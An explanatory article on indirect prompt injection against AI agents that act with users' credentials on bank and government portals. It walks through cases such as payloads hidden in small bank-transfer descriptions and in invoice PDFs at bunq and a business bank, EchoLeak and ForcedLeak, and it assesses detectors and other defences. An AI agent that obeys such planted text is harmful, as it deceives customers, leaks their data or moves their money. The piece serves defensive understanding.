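# Malicious text in government and bank portals that hijacks AI agents holding a user's credentials

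## How text can take over an agent that holds someone's login

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as filling in a form or sending a payment, as well as answering questions. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text. Other software turns some of that text into operations such as opening a web page, searching a mailbox or looking up an account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, adds that an agent maintains its state over several exchanges and carries out plans of more than one step. The term covers both a bank's chat assistant that can fetch a customer's statement and a program that works through a website alone.

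A *credentialed agent* can act with a person's or an institution's authority. It may have a password, work in a browser where its user has already logged in, or hold an access token, which is a digital pass for particular data or operations. An agent needs some such authority to check a balance, file a benefits form or pay an invoice.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker writes instructions into material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or the description on a bank transfer, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. (A "prompt" is the text given to a language model.) The attacker doesn't need access to the agent. The planted text is the *payload*, and an injection that succeeds in making the agent serve the attacker's aim is a *hijack*. Dang tells customers in *Prompt Injection*, an explainer on the website of the Association of German Banks,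 that the hidden instructions are "not meant for you, but for the AI system".

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user typed into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model fetches documents for itself, anyone who can write one of those documents can give the model instructions. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they built themselves. They classified the threats by outcome, such as data theft, fraud and intrusion, rather than by technique, so that the classification would still apply as techniques changed. One of their scenarios, still mostly a forecast in early 2023, was an assistant that reads its owner's email, has access to personal data and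 can send messages.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the newly fetched bank record as a single sequence, and predicts the next fragment of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the database runs something a visitor typed into a web form as though it were a command. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no separate channel for such text, and the article concludes that prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure.

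Developers label each stretch of text with its role (operator, user, or "tool" for fetched material) and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. But the label is only more input. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much it matters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then ran it on text whose style and label disagreed. When text phrased like a user's request carried the tool label, the classifier's reading for one model was about 88 percent "user" and 9 percent "tool", which means style had outweighed the label.

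The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent where the confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. This is a correlation, but the classifier measured the confusion before the model produced any output, so the confusion was not a by-product of the hijack.

Not every planted instruction succeeds. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against all but one of the models. The researchers attribute such resistance largely to familiarity with known attacks. If they are right, it is a poor guide to how a model handles unfamiliar attacks.

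*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out a low rate of successful attacks, or controls outside the model such as privilege separation, in which the part of a system that reads untrusted text cannot itself choose or authorise actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that labels and written warnings are useful but are not a hard security boundary.

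### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the billing information was lost.

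Hardy traced the fault to a program that had "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's, but could not specify which to use for each task. Hardy proposed the "capability", a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users could then pass on only the access they already had.

A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the idea to a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments.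 The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

The user in Hardy's compiler example could supply only a file name, where a file name was expected, but someone who gets text in front of an agent can give it a whole new task. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Taken literally, the rule would leave an agent with no power over the account while it reads a stranger's payment note, because the stranger has none. That is safe, but it would also stop the agent from paying a bill it had just read.

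### Whose authority, and in what form

The consequences of a hijack depend on whom the agent acts for. A bank's or agency's *own assistant* runs in the institution's app or website and reads records through its systems. The institution decides which records the model receives and which operations it can start. The security company Blue41 manipulated an assistant of this type, at the digital bank bunq, with a tiny transfer.

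A *personal agent* belongs to the customer or citizen who uses it on the portal. The bank did not build it and may not know it is there. Some US banks now restrict such agents.

An *agent working for an official*, or for any employee with similar powers, reads what the public sends in. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to get a better result. The attacker here is an applicant, and the victims are the institution and the other applicants. Such an agent may also have access to many people's files, while a personal agent usually has access to only one person's.

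An agent given a shared password can do whatever the account holder can do after logging in, and the website has little basis for telling the two apart. Developers can avoid handing the password to the model. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this approach in Google's Chrome browser, where the model has no direct access to stored passwords and the browser asks the user before signing in to a site on the agent's behalf.

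An agent working in a *logged-in session* does not need the user's password. Once a person has signed in, the website recognises the browser by a small file called a cookie, so an agent using that browser is signed in too. OpenAI describes the agent in its Atlas browser as clicking and typing "just as you would". OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* also describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent does not use existing cookies and does not log in to any account without specific approval. The company recommends this mode to reduce the risk that an attacker will reach the user's data or act as the user.

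A *scoped token* is designed to give narrower access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets the standard by which an application obtains "limited access" to a service on an owner's behalf. The application never handles the owner's password. It receives a token, which an earlier IETF draft of the standard describes as denoting "a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". Scoped access is permission with such limits on data, actions, amounts or times.

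ChatGPT's link to US bank accounts is an example of a narrow scope. OpenAI launched it in May 2026 through Plaid, a company that connects applications to financial institutions. The link is read-only, so ChatGPT can analyse balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot move money (Quartz, 2026). It also cannot see full account numbers, according to American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*. These limits reduce what a hijacked agent can do with the account, but they do not keep malicious text out, because the transactions the agent can read include text from other people.

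### What outsiders can write on a genuine portal

A bank's or government department's website looks like the work of one author, but much of what an agent finds after login comes from elsewhere:

- payment references and transaction descriptions, which the sender of the money writes
- merchant names and other merchant details
- messages to customer support or to a caseworker, and emails that the institution has filed with the case
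- uploaded documents, such as invoices, CVs and supporting evidence, with any notes inside them
- notes in a customer-relations system, where staff may have pasted a customer's own words
- on shopping and other public sites, reviews and content from third parties such as advertisers

Most of these fields existed before anyone thought of connecting language models to them, and their designers had no reason to treat free text as dangerous. Virgin Money's developer documentation describes the transaction narrative as "unstructured text". Some systems let an application work without the narrative. Open Banking's *Transactions*, part of the UK specification for sharing account records, requires banks to withhold the narrative and merchant details from any application that lacks permission for detailed data.

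A genuine web address shows that a page came from the bank's server, but not that the bank wrote everything on it. In October 2025 OpenAI's security chief recommended the logged-in mode of Atlas for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced with some scepticism. The advice is reasonable protection against websites that criminals run. It is weaker for a bank portal, because even a trustworthy bank may display text from anyone able to send the customer a cent.

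### From request to reply

Suppose a customer opens a banking app and asks the assistant for a summary of recent transactions. Nobody is attacking anyone. In the general design that Blue41 describes, the request goes through these steps:

1. The app passes the customer's question to the assistant, whose model already has the bank's standing instructions.
2. The assistant requests the relevant records from the bank's systems.
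3. The records come back. The bank's own systems generated the dates and amounts, but a shop supplied its trading name and a friend typed a note about a shared dinner. *Outside text enters here.*
4. Software places the records in the model's input, in the same stream as the bank's instructions and the customer's question.
5. The model writes a summary, and the app displays it under the bank's name.

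Every ordinary security check passes because the customer is who they claim to be, the transfers took place and the records are accurate. The summary also needs the friend's note to say what the money was for. Blue41 advises banks to pass such fields to the model only when the task needs them, which would keep the note out when a customer asks for a total but probably not when they ask for an explanation of the payments.

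If the friend's note were replaced with a payload, steps one to four would run exactly as before. The possible harm at step five depends on what the assistant can do.

*Misleading the user* requires only the ability to reply. A read-only assistant can still show the customer a false warning or send them to a fraudulent page. The message is more believable than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real transactions.

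To leak data, an agent needs access to something private and a way to send it out. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, list API calls (requests from one program to another), emails and web requests among the routes. An assistant confined to one app may have few of these routes, but a browser agent has many. Parker warns that an unrestricted browser agent could carry data to an unrelated site from one where the user is logged in.

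*Taking an action* requires permission to change something, such as to pay, submit, approve or delete. Li and colleagues stress that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't undo a transaction an agent has already executed. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but only after the money has left the account. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a demonstration banking assistant, using a note on an invoice meant to redirect a bill payment from the real vendor to someone else. In one run, the assistant read the invoice, chose a payee and a payment method, and then reached a confirmation gate, where an action waits for a person's approval. The exchange ended there with no payment submitted.

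## Bank transfers that carried instructions to two banks' assistants

The Dutch digital bank bunq has about 20 million customers and an AI assistant named Finn. In December 2023, Finn effectively replaced the search function in bunq's app, according to the trade publication CX Today. Customers ask it questions such as how much they spend on groceries in an average month, and bunq says it handles about 97 percent of support activity. So a customer who asks Finn to go through their payments is using the app as bunq intended.

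In 2026 two groups of security researchers showed how a stranger could exploit such a request. One tested bunq's assistant, and the other the chatbot of a business bank it did not name. Both banks have since fixed the flaws.

### A false request inside bunq's app

Blue41 ran the bunq test as a controlled demonstration, with no real victim. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attacker whose only action was to send the target €0.02 with a payload in the transaction description. When the customer later opened the app and asked a routine question, such as what their recent transactions were, the payload reached the model along with the other records. The customer then saw what looked like a request from the bank to prove their identity again.

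Accounts of the case differ on the amount, though the difference doesn't affect how the attack works. The original article of 29 April gives €0.02. A later copy on Blue41's site omits bunq's name and gives €0.01 in a picture caption but €0.02 in the text. The headline used when the case was posted to the forum Hacker News in June also gives €0.01.

Some readers on Hacker News doubted that the attack mattered much in practice. One said the customer has to receive money from a stranger, ask the assistant about it and then click the link it provides. Vissers, posting as tvissers in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (2026), agreed that this was "not a one-click account takeover" but said the customer doesn't have to ask about the payment, because any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions can bring in the payload too.

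Another reader noted that a bank transfer identifies its sender, which should deter attackers who use their own accounts but matters less to a criminal who controls somebody else's. The attacker also has to make a separate transfer for each target, whereas one planted web page can reach many agents.

Another complaint in the thread was that the article contained no proof and read like an advertisement. The public evidence is Blue41's own account. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a reason to present the problem as widespread. But the original article named the bank and described joint work on the repair, which would be risky for a security company to invent.

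The demonstration stopped at a deceptive message, and Vissers and Van hamme do not say what else the tested version could have done. bunq has been giving Finn more powers. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, Finn can fill in invoice details and set up payments from receipts and documents that customers upload. In an article The Stack produced in partnership with Amazon Web Services, Benjamin Kleppe, who leads machine learning engineering at bunq, said Finn can act in a customer's name and "authenticate as you whilst you are talking to it". Anthropic, which supplies one of Finn's models, published a customer story, *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, that mentions a plan to let customers move money between their own accounts by asking. An assistant with these powers is a credentialed agent, and a hijacker could use it to do much more than show a false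 message unless the bank's other checks stopped the attack.

### Why the filters let the text through

bunq already had filters in place. Vissers and Van hamme explain that the payload contained none of the familiar phrases of an injection and blended in with ordinary transaction data. They compare a crude injection, which a filter catches with high confidence, with a more careful one that is difficult to tell from a normal description when read by itself.

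Payment notes often contain requests, such as a landlord asking a tenant to update a standing order. A filter that reads a single note can't take into account what the customer will ask, which other records the model will read with it, or whether the assistant can write links. A sentence that is harmless on a printed statement can be dangerous when it is given to a model that writes to customers in the bank's name.

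OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar argument about "AI firewalls", which try to classify incoming text as malicious or regular. OpenAI's security staff have found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Detecting such text is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI was written as an ordinary work email and succeeded in half of the tests.

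Biswas (2026) measured this problem in *Confidently Wrong* by testing three publicly released injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. These detectors estimate the probability that a text is an attack, and the application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly block about 1 percent of harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept the threshold fixed while changing the kind of attack.

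The share of attacks missed ranged from 1 percent to 97 percent. The average probability of attack that the detectors assigned to the ones they missed was 1 percent or less. All three confidently passed instructions in ordinary documents that changed the model's behaviour without using harmful-sounding words. Biswas also ran the injections against two working models to check whether the missed ones were effective, and found that the detectors had let through most of the attacks that worked.

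A bank choosing a detector could easily overlook poor performance on attacks, because the usual measure of whether a detector's probabilities are trustworthy averages over all the texts in a test, and most of those are harmless. On a collection of emails and tables with 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks that planted scams or misinformation, Meta's detector had an average error of only 0.06. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.91, meaning that the detector gave a real attack, on average, about a 9 percent chance of being one. Malicious notes must be far rarer in a bank's records, so the average error there would be even lower and would reflect performance on attacks even less.

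Biswas's result fits what Vissers and Van hamme describe, since Biswas traced the misses to detectors that respond to harmful-sounding content and largely ignore whether a document gives instructions. Biswas did not test bunq's filters, whose design is not public.

Making a filter stricter has its own cost. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of injection detection on web pages, the lowest false-alarm rate among the most capable models was that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which rejected roughly 4 to 5 percent of harmless pages. If a filter treated payment notes the same way, a customer with 100 transactions a month would have four or five innocent ones blocked. (Payment notes are much shorter than web pages, so the real rate could be quite different.)

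The same test gives a reason to keep filters anyway. Across fifteen models, in 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when its only task was to classify it. So a model that can recognise an attack may still obey it in the middle of a job, and a separate check beforehand would have stopped about three-quarters of those failures. Such a check is worthwhile as one layer of protection, but it would miss far too many attacks to be the only safeguard for a customer's login.

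### The fixes discussed with bunq

Vissers and Van hamme list four options they discussed with bunq, and say that they and the bank then checked together that the chosen measures resolved the flaw. They don't say which options bunq adopted, which Willison complained about in the thread tvissers started. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the repair blocks a whole class of attack or mainly the version Blue41 tried.

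The first option was to send the model fewer fields that outsiders can write. Readers in the thread proposed a stricter form, in which the model never sees the note. It would handle a placeholder, and ordinary software would put the real text on the customer's screen. This would work for a request to list recent transactions, which arguably needs no language model beyond the step of understanding the question. Like the milder form, it fails when the customer asks what the payments were for. (Privilege separation, which the CaMeL system develops much further, starts from the same idea.)

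bunq's own design has a component that might look like such a barrier. Kleppe told The Stack that when a customer is missing a payment, a subordinate model searches the records and passes a short extract to the main model, which writes the answer. bunq introduced subordinate models to cut costs and improve answers. The extract is still text that a model wrote after reading strangers' notes, so an instruction could survive the summary. Several people in the Hacker News thread raised the same objection to having a second model supervise the first.

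A second option was to separate data from instructions more clearly. This can make a hijack less likely but can't rule one out, because it has the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured in labels.

Restricting outbound links is more dependable. If the software around the model removes every link that doesn't lead to one of the bank's own pages, a false login request can't link the customer to an outside site, however persuasive its wording. The rule works without anyone judging whether a note is malicious. It doesn't remove false statements in plain text, and Blue41 also recommends limiting an assistant's ability to ask for credentials or start sensitive procedures.

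The last option was to monitor the assistant for unusual behaviour, which is what Blue41 sells. Its product profiles how an assistant normally works, including the data it fetches, the tools it uses and the form of its replies, and raises an alert when the assistant departs from that profile. A banking assistant that adds an outside web address, or leaves out information it normally shows, would stand out. The reasoning is sound, since an attacker can change the wording of a payload more easily than its purpose. But Blue41 does not report how many attacks its monitoring catches or how many false alarms it raises, and an alert that arrives after the customer has read the message may come too late.

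### Web code in a business bank's chat

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (10 August 2026) describes the second case, which began when a researcher at the security firm tried the new AI chatbot of the firm's own business bank. The chatbot could look up customer data and trigger actions such as adding a beneficiary (someone the customer can pay). The researcher asked it to add a beneficiary whose name contained a fragment of web code. The chat window treated the fragment as part of the page instead of displaying it as text, and within two minutes of first using the chatbot, the researcher had got code to run inside the bank's web application.

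This type of flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. A web page mixes text for people with code for the browser, and certain characters mark where code begins. If a site displays outside text without neutralising those characters, the browser can run any code in that text, with the same access to the visitor's logged-in session as the site's own code. Web developers have dealt with this for decades in comment boxes and search fields, but here the outside text reached the page through a language model's reply.

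In Positive Security's demonstration, the code loaded another program from an outside server, used the customer's session to request their email address from the bank, and sent it out. The testers deliberately chose a small piece of data. The bank had not set a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a browser may load a page's code and could have interrupted the attack. According to Positive Security, the only remaining barrier to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

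So far the researcher had attacked only their own account. An outsider would have had to persuade a customer to paste strange text into the chat, which few people would do. Indirect prompt injection made this unnecessary, and the testers demonstrated two ways to deliver the text.

Businesses receive invoices from strangers and may well ask an assistant to process them. The testers made a PDF with text that a person would not notice but the model would read. This text contained the web code and instructions that led the assistant to repeat the code in its reply. When a customer uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary named in it, the code ran and the attacker gained access to the customer's session.

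The testers sent two one-cent transfers to their own company's account, with the attack in the reference text. To trigger it, the customer would only have to ask the chatbot about transactions. References on European transfers are limited to 140 characters and exclude the symbols that web code needs, so this attack would be very unlikely to succeed on an ordinary banking page. These limits gave little protection here because a model interprets what it reads and then writes new text, which the payment network's rules don't cover.

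The evidence for the second route is weaker. The testers were using their firm's real account on live banking systems and did not want to send a long series of suspicious payments, so in the recorded demonstration they repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot. A real victim would not do that, and the invoice demonstration did not need it. The recording shows that text from a transfer can reach the chat window and run as code, but not how reliably the transfers would work alone.

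Positive Security also left two possibilities untested. The bank forwarded one test conversation to a human support agent, whose screen might have had the same flaw. The bank also advertises AI agents that continuously analyse transactions, and these would have read the same references.

### Three days in July

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, heard nothing, and wrote again on 15 July. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes later, and about two and a half hours after that it said the issue should be fixed. A quick retest the same afternoon suggested that the chat now neutralised code in every reply.

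The bank at first wrongly classified the flaw as "scoped only to your user" and concluded that nobody could use it against other customers. That would have been correct for many flaws of this kind, where the dangerous text comes from the person typing and harms only that person. But a chatbot that reads invoices and payment references also takes in text from other people. The bank's staff had considered only text typed into the chat box, and they accepted that one customer could attack another only after Positive Security explained the other ways text could reach the chatbot.

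### Two outlets for the same planted text

OpenAI's security staff analyse such attacks by looking for a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. At both banks, the source was the text that anyone can attach to a small transfer. The sink at bunq was the assistant's ability to write a persuasive message to the customer, while at the business bank it was the browser's ability to run code.

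The bunq attack works only if the customer believes the message and acts on it, so an alert customer can defeat it. In the second case, the customer only has to ask an ordinary question and has no further decision to make until something triggers multi-factor authentication.

If a chat page runs code from the assistant's replies, that code has the permissions of the customer's session, whatever the assistant itself can do. A bank with such a page would have been exposed to data theft, and perhaps more, even if it had restricted its chatbot to reading. Vissers and Van hamme argue that the risk of a hijack grows with the assistant's capabilities, which holds for attacks that work through the assistant's own tools but not for code that runs in the browser.

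The more serious flaw was easier to fix. The standard remedy, output encoding, replaces the characters that signal code with equivalents that the browser displays as plain text. It works on every reply, even if the model has been hijacked. Browsers and databases can reliably separate instructions from data, while language models cannot, but the bank had not used this protection for the chatbot's replies. Developers can prevent this flaw without solving prompt injection by treating everything a model writes as untrusted, like text from an anonymous visitor.

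bunq had no equivalent remedy available, because an assistant that can't write to customers is useless. The bank could restrict links and requests for credentials, but the main sink had to stay open. The same is true of the business bank after its repair. Encoding stops code from running and does nothing to make the model ignore planted instructions, so a payment reference might still alter what the chatbot tells a customer unless the bank has other controls.

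### Earlier cases, and other banks

Researchers had already found chatbots whose replies were displayed unsafely. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews showed that a single message to Lenovo's customer-service chatbot could make it reply with working web code and expose session cookies, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*. They warned that attackers could also redirect support agents to malicious sites, a risk similar to one that Positive Security did not test at its bank. Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025). A month later, *Yellow.ai's Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports* (Willing, 2025) described a similar flaw at Yellow.ai, which builds chatbots for other companies. Yellow.ai replied that the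 flaw affected only an experimental demonstration on its website.

In those two cases the attacker typed into the chat. *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) reported an indirect version in April, three months before the business bank's flaw became known. During a security assessment, planted text caused an AI agent in a web application to put working code into a screen of proposed changes. The application did not belong to a bank, but the sequence was much the same.

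No third bank appears to have published a comparable case as of early December 2026, but the setup that made the attacks possible is fairly common. CFOtech UK's *Revolut launches AI assistant as banks shift to chat* (2026) reports that both Revolut and the British bank Starling have put assistants into their apps. Revolut tells customers that its assistant uses their spending data and may use their transaction history. These descriptions don't show that either assistant is vulnerable. Dang's advice for the German banks' association is a general warning and mentions no incident at a member bank. The US reports in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* concern agents that customers brought themselves.

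The lack of further reports is weak evidence that other assistants are safe. Positive Security easily found the flaw it reported, but only because it happened to have an account at the business bank whose chatbot was vulnerable. Outside researchers without an account there could not have tested the chatbot.

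## Government services: forms, emails and uploads that agents read

Governments have given their public assistants much less power than bunq has given Finn. At the end of 2026, the official assistants in the United States and the United Kingdom answered questions about public services, but citizens still had to log in and submit their own forms. Planted text could do more damage through an agent used by an official, or through a citizen's own agent using the portal.

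### Assistants that explain but do not file

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) describes a chat box much like ChatGPT's that accepts typed or spoken questions and attachments. Visitors don't need an account. If someone asks about Social Security retirement benefits, America.gov explains how early and where they can apply, and what information they will need. It can't file the application for them (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

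America.gov holds no citizen's login, so a hijack could probably do no more than mislead a visitor or expose what they had typed or uploaded. Uploads are one way for outside text to reach the model. People can give the site PDFs that agencies have sent them and ask questions about the contents, and a forged letter would reach it the same way as a real one.

The potential harm will grow if the government carries out its plans for the site. Its list of coming features includes completing "forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027, with Medicare enrolment and passport applications among the examples. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that, at the launch, the president signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. An assistant that enrols someone in Medicare has to act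 in that person's name, so a forged letter could lead it to submit a false filing rather than just give a misleading answer, as it would today.

The UK has two separate projects, both using Anthropic's Claude models. GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026 and answers questions on topics such as tax, childcare and pensions. It is meant to save people from searching more than 80,000 pages, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). Its developers designed it to answer only from government guidance, as they explain in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

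The other project is an assistant that Anthropic is helping the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology build, reported in late January in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026). Anthropic calls it "agentic" and plans to start with job seekers. It will give career advice, help people find training, direct them to the right services and remember earlier conversations, though users will control what it remembers. The department's August 2025 tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*, also asked for "tailored guidance" on major life events. Neither description includes logging in to a benefits account or submitting a claim. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* expected a pilot later in 2026, but there seems to have been no public report by early December that it had begun.

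The word "agentic" is therefore a poor guide to risk. An assistant that plans several steps of advice may have no authority to act, although one that stores a job seeker's circumstances does hold private data that could leak. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the GOV.UK team said it was exploring "simple transactions", inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, so at least one government appears to be ahead of the UK. California's more cautious assistant offers next steps and links, and AskCA's *California government AI assistant* page tells people to describe their situation without personal information.

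### Strangers' files on official domains

America.gov's operators promise that "every answer comes from official government websites" and that third parties never influence the accuracy of the answers. Using only official sources excludes most of the web, including fraudsters' own sites, but strangers can sometimes publish on official sites too. In June 2023 TechCrunch reported that scammers had used upload features to place advertisements for hacking services on the websites of several US state and local governments and a federal agency.

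Those scammers targeted human readers and search engines, not AI agents, and nobody has reported that America.gov drew an answer from such a file. Its operators could exclude the parts of a site that hold public uploads. The case still shows that a government web address, like a bank's, is weak evidence of who wrote a document. An assistant that searches 29,000 websites depends on the upload settings of each one, unless its operators check the pages separately.

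### Citizens write with AI, and offices read with it

If official assistants don't file forms, citizens might use their own agents. The best evidence on this comes from *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which studies surges in demand that strain public services. It scanned 12 countries and 2,288 candidate services for surges linked to AI. A case counted only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to submit, demand had visibly changed, and an official or another reputable source blamed AI for the change.

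Eighty-four cases in 11 of the countries qualified. In 87 percent of them, the surge came from people using language models to easily produce legally sophisticated text, such as court claims, complaints and planning objections, which they then submitted by hand. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident".

That absence may be weak evidence because, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, officials can recognise an AI-written letter by its style, but a structured form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Citizens may already be using credentialed agents on government portals without the agency noticing. However, the researchers also note that agents still have trouble with complicated logins, which are common on government portals.

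In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded to the surge with AI tools of their own, for example to analyse public comments or detect fake medical certificates. The study is about volume, not hijacks, but planted text could reach these tools. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. A caseworker who receives one has a strong reason to ask a model for a summary and is unlikely to spot a planted paragraph.

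Most of these tools, like other published examples, handle a single step. Services Australia, which handles welfare and Medicare payments, uses software to check citizens' uploads for missing pages, classify scanned images and send them to the right team, according to its *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. The UK's welfare department is testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review and says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). An attacker can gain little from a tool that can only sort documents, beyond getting a file sent to the wrong place.

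### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a case in which content inside a government portal hijacked a credentialed agent. This is probably more because few such agents exist than because defences are good. Outsiders can also rarely test an agency's internal tools. The closest documented cases come from commercial office software, where agents already read what strangers send and have access to an organisation's records.

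EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* describes Copilot as an office assistant with access to emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents. An outsider could plant text just by emailing it to someone whose organisation used Copilot. Copilot worked with that person's access, so any of their material it could use might leak to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral show in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several protections in succession, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injections.

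The researchers who found the flaw argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C's rule about dropping a model's privileges rests on the same idea. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out.

Aim Labs had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. The fix was on Microsoft's side, so customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

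ForcedLeak is more like an attack on a government service because the planted text arrived through a public web form. Salesforce sells software in which companies keep their customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets them run AI agents on those records. Many companies have a website form where anyone interested can leave their details, and the software stores each entry as a possible customer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the security company Noma found a stranger could write instructions in such a form.

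The text then stayed in the company's records until an employee asked the agent about that entry. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* explains that the agent might then follow the instructions and disclose information such as customers' email addresses. Someone authorized only to fill in a public form could therefore exploit the company's authority over its customer records through the agent.

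Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and had fixed it by 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The main fix lets the agent send its output only to a list of trusted web addresses. Such a list has to be kept up to date, because an attacker who registers an expired address that is still trusted can use it to receive stolen data. Salesforce also had to take back control of one such address.

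Salesforce described the fix as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection", according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). In other words, it assumed that some planted instructions would still work and closed the route by which they did harm. Noma's Alon Tron told Dataconomy that the patches were effective but that getting an AI to recognise a malicious prompt remained complicated. Tron expected Salesforce to follow up with stronger filtering, but Biswas's results with injection detectors suggest that this will help less than the list of trusted addresses.

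### An agent on a caseworker's desk

Suppose a benefits agency gives its caseworkers an agent that reads new applications, looks up related records and drafts a recommendation. Most steps of the ForcedLeak attack would also apply here. An outsider enters malicious text in a public form, the text is stored in the file, and a caseworker later asks the agent a routine question about it. The agent then reads the text with access to many other people's files, which are probably more sensitive than a company's sales contacts. An agency that gave its staff Copilot would also have had the EchoLeak flaw, like any other customer.

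A government agency would find it harder than a bank to keep malicious text away from the model. A bank can total a customer's spending without reading payment notes, but a caseworker has to assess an applicant's account of their illness or rent. The law often requires the agency to process whatever it receives, and a strict filter that wrongly blocked even a few harmless documents in every hundred would delay payments to people entitled to them.

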